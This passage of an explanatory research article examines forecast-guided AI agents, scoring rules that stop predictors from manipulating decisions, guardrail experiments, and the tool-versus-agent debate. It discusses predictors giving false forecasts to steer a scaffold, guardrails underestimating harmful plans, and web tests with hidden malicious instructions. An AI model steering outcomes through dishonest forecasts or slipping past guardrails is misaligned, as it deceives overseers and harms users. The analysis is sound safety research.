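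In practice, the predictor would have little evidence about its own influence, because its dataset predates its release and contains no records of depositors reading its forecasts. Records of how people responded to central banks and rating agencies would help, but people may react differently to a machine with a reputation for being right. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. Whether those results would carry over to a banking panic is an empirical question. The answer could matter a great deal because the two versions of f above differ mainly in how nervous depositors are at the start, and only one of them gives the predictor a safe forecast to announce.

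### Nobody checks the forecast for an option not taken

The website scaffold already uses conditional forecasts, since it asks what would follow from each action. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that this removes the original kind of performativity, because a forecast affects the outcome through people's response to it. The new problem is that the scaffold carries out only one action, so nobody learns whether the forecasts for the others were right.

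Suppose there are two possible repairs. Rewriting a module has a 50% chance of working, and restarting the server has a 25% chance. The scaffold picks the repair with the higher forecast, and the forecaster gets a penalty equal to its squared error on that repair:

| Forecast for rewriting | Forecast for restarting | Repair chosen | Expected penalty | True chance of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 25% (honest) | Rewriting | 0.25 | 50% |
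| 20% (false) | 25% (honest) | Restarting | 0.19 | 25% |

The forecaster gets a better score by giving a false forecast for rewriting, which halves the chance of a fix. Only its forecast for restarting, 25%, is tested, and that forecast is correct, so its record doesn't show that the other was false.

The same thing could happen with the website's original four options. A staged rollout has a 90% chance of fixing the site, so an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.09. Doing nothing has a 5% chance of fixing it, which lowers the expected penalty to 0.05. If the forecaster falsely claimed that the rollout and asking an engineer each had a 3% risk of an outage, the scaffold's 2% limit would leave doing nothing as the only option. The site would then probably stay broken, as the forecaster predicted.

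In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success, no symmetric scoring rule gives the right incentives. A symmetric rule rewards a correct forecast of failure as much as a correct forecast of success. They constructed an asymmetric rule that works for a single expert. But in decision markets, where several experts trade on what each action would achieve, they found that a trader can always benefit from exaggerating.

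### Scoring rules for decisions

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, solve the problem by having the decision maker choose at random, with some chance of taking every action. The score for an action is divided by the probability of taking it. Suppose the scaffold takes the repair with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The weights cancel these probabilities, so the forecaster's expected penalty is simply the sum of the penalties for both repairs:

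honest: 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44

false 20% for rewriting: 0.34 + 0.19 = 0.53.

Honesty is now the predictor's best strategy, but the scaffold must give every action some chance of being taken, including actions its guardrail is meant to block. It could make those actions extremely rare, but an action with a one-in-a-million probability would need a weight of a million and a vast amount of data. The scaffold also has to know the exact probability of each action.

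In 2020 Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that a decision maker can instead pay the forecaster in proportion to how good the result is. If a fix pays 1 and a failure pays 0, honest forecasts earn 0.5 on average and the lie about rewriting earns 0.25. This method requires the decision maker to assign a value to every outcome. It also gives the forecaster only a weak incentive to be accurate, because forecasts of 90% and 10% would lead to the same choice and the same payment as 50% and 25%. Boeken and colleagues strengthen this incentive for the chosen action by adding a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions, so that the forecaster never gains by changing the decision to earn it.

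Paying for results may suit a human consultant, but rewarding a model for results defeats the purpose of building a predictor without goals. A model trained to maximise such rewards would learn to get websites fixed. If the rewards did not account for some harm, the model would have an incentive to give forecasts that led the scaffold to cause it.

Another of Boeken and colleagues' methods targets the source of the problem. The expected squared error has two parts:

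expected penalty = (p − q)² + p(1 − p),

where p is the true probability and q the forecast. The first part measures the forecaster's error and the second how unpredictable the outcome is. The lie about rewriting pays because it reduces the second part. If the decision maker estimates that part from repeated outcomes and subtracts it, both rows of the repair table have an expected penalty of zero. The forecaster then gains nothing by lying about rewriting, but it loses nothing either.

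Hudson's solution is to have two or more predictors compete. With two, each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. Leading the scaffold to an easier repair helps both predictors equally, so neither gains. Suppose both falsely gave rewriting a 20% chance. The scaffold would restart the server, and both would score zero. If one of them switched to the honest 50%, a scaffold that trusts the more favourable forecast for each action would choose rewriting, and the honest predictor would win by

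(0.2 − 0.5)² − (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0.09.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game, the scaffold takes the best action and all the predictors report honestly on it. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The method also works with many actions, because the scaffold can repeatedly compare one half with the other. This takes about ten rounds for 1,000 actions. The predictors still have little reason to be exact about rejected actions unless the scaffold sometimes chooses one at random. Unlike Chen's method, Hudson's lets the scaffold limit the random choice to actions it would be willing to take.

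The theorems assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Without that, lying can pay again. Suppose restarting really has a 40% chance, but the second predictor mistakenly says 10%, and both know that rewriting has a 50% chance. If the first predictor claims 51% for restarting, the scaffold restarts the server, and the first predictor wins by

(0.10 − 0.40)² − (0.51 − 0.40)² ≈ 0.08.

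Honesty would have earned it zero. Hudson names differences in information as the main theoretical gap.

Hudson also tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, with training that let the model raise its score by influencing decisions. Without competition, the model became more accurate about the actions the decision maker chose but less accurate overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. Training with zero-sum competition prevented both problems.

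### What remains when the training data are fixed

A predictor trained only on past records cannot improve its score by changing an outcome, because those outcomes have already happened. Training therefore gives it no direct reward for causing a bank run or making a scaffold reject a good repair. In Hudson's experiment, training a manipulative model as if it were predicting only historical data reduced the manipulation. Zero-sum training with two different predictions from the same model reduced it faster and further.

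A model trained on fixed data might still steer outcomes. Hudson points out that a model trained only on historical data might generalise badly once it is deployed with information that it can influence outcomes. It might also have learned to search internally for the forecast with the best expected score, which would amount to steering whenever its answers had effects. For the Scientist AI, the case against such a hidden process rests on the argument that dangerous predictors are rare, which depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

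Selection can also continue after training. LawZero's rule stops developers from choosing between versions of a predictor by their live records but does not bind customers. If banks and newspapers subscribed to whichever predictor had the best record, the market would favour predictors that made self-fulfilling forecasts. Hudson lists economic competition among the ways performative prediction could arise.

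Someone also still has to write the scaffold's rule for choosing one self-consistent forecast or withholding them all, because the bank has three such forecasts no matter how the predictor was trained.

Forecasts about untried actions also remain unchecked, because past records cover only what people did. The predictor no longer has an incentive to lie about these actions, but it may still be wrong. If it overestimates a repair's chance of success, the scaffold will probably try the repair and record the failure for a later training run. If it underestimates a good repair, the scaffold may never try it, and the mistake can persist through every later dataset. For example, if new software has cut the outage risk of full deployment to 1% but the predictor estimates 8%, a scaffold with a 2% limit will never collect the evidence that would correct the estimate. Trials on test copies of the website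 could provide that evidence without risking the real site, but someone would have to choose to test an option that the scaffold had already rejected.

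## What have experiments with forecast-guided agents found?

Several research teams have built agents that use forecasts before acting. Their predictors were ordinary language models, some fine-tuned to predict what an action would do, but none trained to give honest probabilities. The experiments therefore test the architecture of predictor, scaffold and guardrail, and offer little evidence about LawZero's training method.

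### Forecasts as advice and as a gate

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three designs. In the first, the agent acted without forecasts. In the second, it could request a predictor's forecast about a planned action but was free to ignore it. In the third, a gate allowed or blocked actions based on the forecast. If an action was blocked, the agent had to propose another, which the predictor also assessed.

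Four models took turns as the agent, and each normally served as its own predictor. (The abstract mentions seven policy models, but seven is the number of models that made forecasts in a separate test.)

One set of tasks, HarnessAudit, consists of office workflows such as filing a compliance report. Agents lose safety points for using tools, files or information without permission, and they get partial credit for unfinished work. Both scores run from 0 to 100:

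| Agent | Safety: no forecast | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: no forecast | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

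The gate raised safety for every model, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. It lowered completion for three, most for GLM-5.3-Flash. Advice lowered safety for two models and raised it for the other two.

Some of these differences could be chance. Without forecasts, Qwen3.5-27B had safety scores of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in the paper's three baselines, one for each predictor it was paired with. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is doubtful because it is only slightly larger than that 2-point spread, but the gains of 8.3 for Qwen and 10.1 for GLM are probably real.

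Predictors from other developers did little to help the Qwen agent, though they might be expected to catch mistakes that the agent's own model would miss. With forecasts from Gemini-3.7-Flash, the gate added only 2.7 points, and advice lowered safety by 5.9 points. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were 3.7 and 4.8.

The gate did worse on IS-Bench, a set of simulated household chores. Without forecasts, the agents finished between 78% and 99% of the chores, but the benchmark's checks confirmed only 20% to 28% as finished safely. The gate raised that share from 20% to 33% for Gemini and lowered it from 28% to 21% for GLM. The share fell by less than two percentage points for the other two models.

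GPT-5.6-Terra safely finished 27.5% of chores without access to the predictor's advice and 22% with it. The model never used the predictor on these tasks, so forecasts can't have caused the drop. Either the change in its instructions caused it, or the scores vary by several points from run to run.

Gating also used many more tokens. An average office task took about 135,000 tokens without forecasts, 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with the gate, which is 6.3 times the baseline. On household tasks, the gate used 3.2 times as many tokens as the baseline. Each check resends the history and the rules, and each blocked action leads to a new proposal and another check.

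### Did the gate need correct forecasts?

Zhao and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the forecasts. In one version, they replaced the predictor's explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. The Qwen agent's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They concluded that agents do not faithfully base their decisions on the content of forecasts.

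That conclusion is too strong for the gate. Four of the five kinds of damage left the predictor's verdict of risky or not risky intact, so the gate could still block actions labeled risky. A guardrail written in ordinary code needs only that verdict. The explanation seems to have helped the agent find an acceptable alternative, which would explain the drop in task completion.

The remaining version reversed the gate's verdicts, so it tended to block harmless actions and allow risky ones. Safety still rose, to 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7. With Gemini as the agent, safety reached 100 and completion fell to 4.7. An agent that can hardly do anything has few chances to break a rule, so a higher safety score means little unless completion stays about the same.

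In a further experiment, the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the agent and the gate the actual result. Compared with ordinary forecasts, this raised Gemini's safety from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly increased its completion, but slightly lowered safety for Qwen and GLM. Violations remained for all three, partly because each test covered only one action and the available safety checks. An action can pass and still contribute to a later violation.

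One household task shows how a gate can fail after a correct warning. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the pour, and the predictor's output included advice to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the strip could not be switched off in the simulation. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor scored the risk at 0.45, below the gate's threshold of 0.7, although its output still described the strip as live. The gate allowed the pour, and the task failed its safety check.

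The danger was the same in both proposals, so the predictor should have given them similar scores. A scaffold could check for this kind of inconsistency by comparing each new forecast with earlier forecasts for the same action.

### Agents that ignore or misuse a simulator

When forecasts were optional, agents often didn't request them. In the office workflows, they consulted the predictor on 25% to 47% of tasks. They usually changed their planned action afterwards, but the change turned an unsafe action into a safe one in at most 20% of the relevant cases.

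Some agents treated a forecast of no risk as permission. In one case, an agent asked the predictor about filing a compliance report it had prepared. The predictor found no violation, so the agent filed the report unchanged, but the evaluation recorded a breach of an access rule.

Bad forecasts cannot explain all of this. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a perfect simulator, a copy of the environment in which they could try an action without consequences. The agents were nine models that can process images, and their tasks were grid puzzles, navigation through rooms and handling objects with a simulated robot arm.

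Six of the nine models had lower average success with the simulator available. One did not change, GPT-5-mini gained two points, and GPT-5 gained one. On the robot-arm tasks, seven of the nine did worse, and GPT-4o fell from 51% to 46%.

The smallest Qwen model used the simulator on 7% of tasks. Llama-4-Maverick used it on over 99%, yet had the largest drop in success, from 35% to 27%. Requiring a simulation before every action made average results even worse.

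Agents that ran more simulations tended to fail more often. This may be because hard tasks prompt more simulations, but Qian and colleagues also found agents repeating the same actions or planning endlessly without making progress. In tests with questions about images, a video model supplied the simulations. Agents often used it to illustrate an answer they already favoured, which could make a wrong answer look right. The researchers suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them.

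### Letting the scaffold choose

The scaffold compares the predicted results of the possible actions. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a web agent that proposes several actions. A fine-tuned predictor describes how each would change the page, another model scores the descriptions, and the software takes the action with the highest score. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a similar method in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, with GPT-4o both predicting the changes and scoring them.

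| Study and test | Success without forecasts | Success when forecasts choose |
|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues, WebArena, GPT-4o | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| Chae and colleagues, WebArena, GPT-4o-mini | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| Gu and colleagues, VisualWebArena | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| Gu and colleagues, Online-Mind2Web | 26% | 37% |
| Gu and colleagues, Mind2Web-Live | 20.2% | 25% |

The last two tests used real websites but only about 100 tasks each, so a five-point gain is about five tasks. WebArena has 812 tasks, so its smaller gains are more convincing.

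Chae and colleagues also compared choosing by forecast with giving the forecast to the agent as advice. On map tasks, the GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 11.6% of the time without forecasts. Showing it the forecast and asking it to reconsider raised this to 13.4%, while choosing its actions by score raised it to 22.3%. This is the best evidence in these studies for having the scaffold make the choice, although it comes from one kind of task and one agent.

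Part of the benefit could come from scoring several options, even without forecasts. Both teams tested this by scoring actions directly. In a sample of 200 WebArena tasks, Chae and colleagues' agent succeeded on 18% with direct scoring and 22% with forecasts. Gu and colleagues also found that direct scoring gave only a small part of the improvement.

The results also depended on the quality of the predictor. In the same 200 tasks, replacing the fine-tuned predictor with GPT-4o-mini and only two examples cut the success rate to 17.5%, slightly worse than using no forecasts. Gu and colleagues tried a small model with no special training as the predictor and found no improvement on two of their three tests. After training on 3.1 million recorded web interactions, the same model predicted nearly as well as GPT-4o on the two tests with real websites.

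The predictor still invented things after fine-tuning. Chae and colleagues examined 50 of its wrong predictions and found that 42% described something that should not have appeared, such as a product the shop did not sell.

Forecasting saved time compared with trial and error. On VisualWebArena, an agent that searched by visiting pages and backtracking completed 26.2% of tasks, slightly more than the 23.6% completed with forecasts, but it took roughly four times as long. Backtracking is also impossible after an irreversible step such as placing an order.

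### Checking before an irreversible step

A scaffold could use forecasts only before actions that can't be undone. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in WebShop, a simulated online shop where buying an item ends the task. The agent bought an item only if a fine-tuned predictor forecast that it would meet the customer's request, and otherwise kept shopping.

The check helped all seven agents in the test, but allowing more checks did not always help more:

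| Agent | No checks | Up to 4 checks | Up to 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 33.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 27.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.8% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 65.0% | 62.0% |

Li and colleagues think repeated checks changed the agents' behaviour and made the forecasts less reliable. Another possible reason is that an agent allowed 50 attempts has more chances to find a wrong purchase that the predictor approves.

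### A larger gain from SafePred

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) found much larger benefits from a gate than Zhao's team did. Their agent, GPT-4o, worked on a desktop computer or in a web browser. Before each action, a separate model, Qwen3-Max, predicted the next change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, and compared both with written safety rules. If the predicted risk was too high, the agent received an explanation and had to revise its action and plan.

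They compared this with HarmonyGuard, an existing guardrail that also ran on Qwen3-Max but judged only the current step. In the web tasks, attackers had hidden malicious instructions in the pages.

| Guardrail | Desktop: followed the rules | Desktop: succeeded | Web: followed the rules | Web: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
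| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

HarmonyGuard achieved most of SafePred's improvement in rule-following on the web and half of it on the desktop. SafePred's clearest advantage was in task success, perhaps because its guidance included what the agent should do instead. When the guardrails only had to label recorded web actions as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%.

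The evidence about delayed harm is thin. Of the 100 desktop tasks, 44 involved long-term risks, such as leaving a password in a script. The agent broke the rules on three of these 44 tasks without a guardrail and on none with SafePred. The 35% success rate that the paper gives for SafePred on these tasks is its rate for all 100. The paper's other figures imply that the agent succeeded on 11 of the 44 with SafePred, one more than without a guardrail.

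A language model judged whether the agent had followed the rules and, on the desktop tasks, whether it had succeeded. Results depended heavily on the predictor. With the two best predictors, the agent's rule-following rates were 98% and 99%, and its success rates were 38% and 35%. With the other four, rule-following was 92% to 94% and success was 19% to 24%. SafePred used 1.9 times as many tokens as the unguarded agent and took about three times as long.

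### How far ahead can these predictors see?

Ideally, a guardrail detects harm several steps before it happens. Zhao and colleagues tested seven predictors on recordings of past tasks, asking whether the next action or a later one would break a rule. The predictions covered up to six actions ahead for office workflows and three for household tasks.

Several predictors caught a much smaller share of the risky actions beyond the first step. Not all predictors showed this decline, and Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, held up comparatively well.

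High overall accuracy often hid a predictor's failure to flag risky actions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, and a predictor flags ten of them and no safe ones. It is right about 960 actions, or 96%, but misses 80% of the risky ones.

This test is harder than forecasting for a planning scaffold. To judge an action five steps later, the predictor had to predict what the agent would do in the meantime, which even an ideal predictor often couldn't do with confidence. A scaffold can include the planned steps in its query, though the predictor would still have to predict how the world would respond to them.

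Long simulations worked best in simple, regular settings. The predictors that Li and colleagues fine-tuned got over 99% of next steps exactly right in a text-based household game and 77% to 79% in the online shop. The researchers also let agents finish whole tasks inside the simulation, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. With one predictor, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents working directly in the household game, but only 67% as often in the shop.

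Starting the simulated shop from real search results largely fixed this for one agent, and the figure for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%. Gu and colleagues' web agent did better looking one step ahead than two or three, because longer simulations began to include actions that the predicted page did not offer. Both results support planning again from real observations after each step.

### How well calibrated are AI forecasters?

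AI systems have become very good at forecasting events in the news, which is a different task from predicting a web page. The main test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions come from prediction markets and from databases of things like share prices. As Epoch AI explains, they are about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so models cannot have seen the answers in training.

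Language models are often compared with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared error, where lower is better. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best language models scored 0.017 worse than superforecasters. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed.

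In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

There is some dispute about what parity on ForecastBench means. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that on market questions, where forecasters can see the market's price, none of 527 forecasters, human or AI, had clearly beaten that price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported a larger gap on these questions in spring 2026 between superforecasters (Brier score 0.039) and the best AI (0.059). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, and its figures predate the July result.

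The Brier score measures both calibration and how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events forecast at 10% happen about 10% of the time. Suppose ten of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 10% for every event is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09. One who says 50% for 20 events that include all ten, and 0% for the rest, is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score of 0.05, because the forecaster knows more about which events will happen.

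Language models' raw probabilities may need correcting. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), from Bridgewater AIA Labs, describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The system searched the news, used a supervising agent to reconcile different forecasts, and applied statistical adjustments to counter the models' biases. A scaffold could adjust its predictor's answers in the same way if it had enough past outcomes to learn from.

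Small probabilities are the main concern for a guardrail. If an action has a 3% chance of causing an outage and the predictor estimates 1%, the error adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, about a fortieth of the 0.017 gap with superforecasters. But a guardrail with a 2% limit would wrongly allow the action. A predictor could therefore match superforecasters on ForecastBench and still make errors that would make a guardrail unsafe.

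The guardrail's questions are also of a different kind, because its forecasts are all conditional on an action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash, among the remaining challenges.

### Why do the results differ?

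Forecasts offered as optional advice had the weakest record, while forecasts used to choose among several actions improved success in every main comparison. Gates, which use a forecast to allow or block an action, gave mixed results. In the SafePred and Zhao experiments, the gate judged one proposed action at a time, so after a block, progress depended on the agent finding a better action. A scaffold with several candidates could move straight to the next one.

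The agents differed too. SafePred paired GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with a newer predictor, so the agent may have learned things from the guidance that it could not have worked out itself. Zhao's agents mostly received forecasts from their own model and could often foresee dangers without help. In one household task, an agent with no forecasts switched off an electric fan before cleaning it. The web agents also started from success rates below 30%, so they had plenty of room to improve.

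But a better predictor can be at most part of the explanation. How an agent turns a forecast into a decision seems to matter at least as much as how good the forecast is. Most of Qian's agents did worse even with perfect simulations. Zhao's Qwen agent gained less from the gate when another model made the forecasts. HarmonyGuard used the same model as SafePred but barely raised success on the desktop.

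Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Zhao's team called the effect of forecasts inconsistent because safety did not rise steadily from no forecast to advice to gate, and because completion often fell. But in their office results, safety was higher with the gate for all four models. Someone who cares mainly about preventing violations could reasonably read those results as support for gating, despite the large drop in completion.

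### What would a decisive test need?

None of these experiments tested the complete design, in which a scaffold compares several candidates, blocks the dangerous ones and applies an explicit decision rule to the rest. Unlike LawZero's log-odds guardrail, none of the gates compared the risk of acting with the risk of withholding the action.

To test LawZero's training method, researchers would have to compare two predictors in the same scaffold, one trained by that method and the other an ordinary language model. The predictors would need similar general ability, because otherwise a difference in safety could come from one being better informed.

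The agent without forecasts should get the same number of tokens as the agent with forecasts, which it could use to reread the rules or reconsider its plan. Zhao's gated agent used 6.3 times as many tokens as its baseline, so some of the benefit might have come from the extra thinking. Another control would be a gate that blocks the same share of actions at random. If random blocking raised safety just as much, the forecasts would not explain the improvement.

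The predictors should give probabilities, and the researchers should check those probabilities for blocked actions as well as permitted ones. Running a blocked action in a copy of the environment would show whether the block was necessary. The test should also include a proposer that searches for harmful plans that the predictors forecast as unlikely to cause harm.

The test would need many tasks if the harms were rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious violations from 1% of tasks to 0.5%, researchers would need to run about 4,700 tasks with the guardrail and another 4,700 without it. Zhao's gated agents used 850,000 tokens per office task, and at that rate the guarded tasks alone would use about four billion tokens.

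## Can such a system compete with agents trained to act?

The experiments with forecast-guided agents mostly compared an agent with forecasts to the same agent without them. A company deciding what to deploy has to make a harder comparison, between a scaffolded predictor and an agent trained by reinforcement learning to get results. AI safety researchers debated an earlier form of this choice in the 2010s, before either kind of system was very capable.

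### Tool AI and agent AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell explained why he would not recommend donating to the institute, a research group that later became MIRI. One of his objections was that it neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore.

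In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to a person. Programmers can usually separate these steps, so he expected that even very intelligent AI could work as a tool. He saw no reason for a tool to deceive its users, because it would have no aim that deception could serve.

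Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, replied that finding good plans already involves much of the danger. No program can check every possible action, so a system that plans better than people has to search selectively and may have to invent methods that its users don't understand. If it proposes a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, the users may be unable to confirm what the protein it encodes would do. Training the system to give explanations that people accept would make their reactions part of what it optimises. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) summarises two of his points, that tool AI is not trivial and that it is not obviously how general AI should or will develop.

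*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that the problem comes from searching for powerful plans, whether an agent carries them out or an oracle only prints them. For example, a patch that opens a hidden account does so whether the scaffold or an engineer installs it. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool is one of its owner's resources, so the best plan it finds may be to use the tool as an agent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* similarly objects to LawZero's design because asking it how to cure cancer could produce a list of steps that includes building an agent to do it.

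Yudkowsky's argument still applies when the system is split into a predictor and a scaffold. The guardrail is meant to address it by forecasting the harm a plan would do, but a search for powerful plans also tends to find plans whose harm the guardrail underestimates.

### Why agents might win

Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents even if the tools were safe, partly because waiting for human decisions slows them down. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. In the website example, if the software takes one minute to choose a repair and an engineer takes nine to approve it, making the software ten times as fast would cut the total only from 10 minutes to 9.1. Removing the engineer would cut it to one minute.

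People can also stop adding anything useful. In advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. But Gwern writes that from about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick.

The other part of the argument is that an agent can be more intelligent, because it can choose which parts of a problem to spend computation on, which data to learn from and which experiments to run. Suppose the company wants to know how many simultaneous visitors, up to 1,000, its server can handle. A system that chooses its own tests can start at 500 and keep halving the range, so it needs only ten tests. A system that learns from whatever traffic arrives might need about 1,000 observations to be as precise. Gwern cites a similar result for a toy problem, in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error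 of ε from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε).

Gwern's main example is AlphaGo. Its networks first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made the program about as good as a professional. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it could explore positions that never appeared in those games.

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof covers the best possible system of each kind and doesn't show how hard either is to train. Gwern calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

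Later developments fit parts of both views. Language models acquired broad knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting in the world. Companies then trained them to act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, says they did so because agents make business sense and users want them.

### How much a scaffold recovers

The scaffolded predictor is no longer a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it carries out its own choices. That gives it some of the advantages on Gwern's list:

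| Advantage of an agent | Does a scaffolded predictor have it? |
|---|---|
| Acts without waiting for a person | Yes, unless the guardrail requires approval |
| Chooses what to compute and look up | Yes, through the Explainer and approved tool calls |
| Chooses experiments | Yes, but only a new round of training can build the results into the predictor |
| Trains on the success of its own actions | No |

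In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio answered the worry about experiments by pointing out that a good predictor can also estimate how informative an experiment would be. Suppose the website's fault is equally likely to be in the database or the network. Restarting the database on the live site would settle the question, which is worth one bit of information, but it carries a 20% risk of an outage. A search of the logs would point to the right component 90% of the time. That is worth

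1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits,

and carries no risk. A scaffold with a guardrail would search the logs. It can therefore run experiments, but it learns more slowly than an unrestricted agent whenever the most informative ones are dangerous.

Training an agent on the success of its own actions is harder to replace. A Go scaffold could play thousands of games, and developers could train a new predictor on the records to forecast which moves lead to wins. LawZero's rules allow this if the games enter the dataset as ordinary records. But the more often developers repeated the cycle, the closer it would come to the feedback from consequences that Bengio and colleagues rule out. It is an open question how many rounds they could run before the safety argument no longer held, and each round would require another training run.

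### Bengio's case for equal or better ability

Bengio expects a Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained with the same data and computing power. It would use the same raw data, network architectures and basic training method (stochastic gradient descent), and differ only in its training objective and how software prepares the data. Advances that other developers make in memory or continual learning (updating a model as new information arrives) should therefore carry over. Bengio also considers the new objective closer to ordinary pre-training than to reinforcement learning, which he finds harder to get working.

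He gives two reasons to expect an advantage. The first is that the Explainer's statements are scored separately, which should make its reasoning sounder. A language model's reasoning can be persuasive nonsense. The second is that the predictor would learn causes, which tend to stay the same when circumstances change. If the website's company installed new traffic software, a model that had learned only that outages often follow full deployments would keep forecasting outages, but a model that had learned why they follow could revise its forecast.

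Wiblin doubted this, because companies would presumably be investing in the approach if it produced more capable models. Bengio replied that companies did not understand it, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to the current method. LawZero published the theory in July 2026, so if companies still show no interest, lack of understanding will become a less convincing explanation over time.

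In principle the design loses no predictive power, because a good enough predictor could reproduce a language model token by token. The theory paper does not test this, and the conversion could require much more computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, asking about each one would take 100,000 queries per token of text. Repeatedly asking which half of the remaining vocabulary contains the next token would take about 17. A 500-token answer would then need roughly 8,500 queries, while an ordinary language model would need 500 steps.

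Extra caution could also make the system less useful. Where data are scarce, an honest predictor's forecasts would be uncertain, so the scaffold would often abstain when a competitor's agent would act.

### Can records replace practice?

The best current agents owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning on outcomes, such as whether a program passed its tests. Wiblin recalled that a year or two earlier, knowledgeable models had struggled to navigate a web page and needed much more training to be useful. In response, Bengio proposed training the predictor on recorded trajectories, which show what an agent did and what happened next. These can come from any agent, including ones that failed, so the predictor could learn from agents trained by reinforcement learning without being trained that way itself.

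The drawback is that recorded agents may never have reached the situations the new system gets into. If each step of a task has a 95% chance of staying within the situations the records cover, a 20-step task will stay within them throughout only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. A reinforcement learner gets practice in the unfamiliar situations its own mistakes lead to, while the predictor has to generalise to them or wait for new records. If other companies' agents supply most of the records, the predictor will also tend to learn about new techniques after those agents have mastered them.

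*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes the stronger claim that a system needs either causal assumptions or actions of its own to work out the correct causal model, so labs that let their AI explore would always be ahead. A reply to the post points out that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The post's author answered that a system relying on these would be indexing human knowledge rather than doing science.

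That answer leaves out records of other people's experiments. If a drug trial assigned patients to treatment by coin toss, its results are evidence about cause and effect even for a predictor that took no part. The objection is much stronger for questions nobody has tested, which include many of the most valuable ones in science and engineering.

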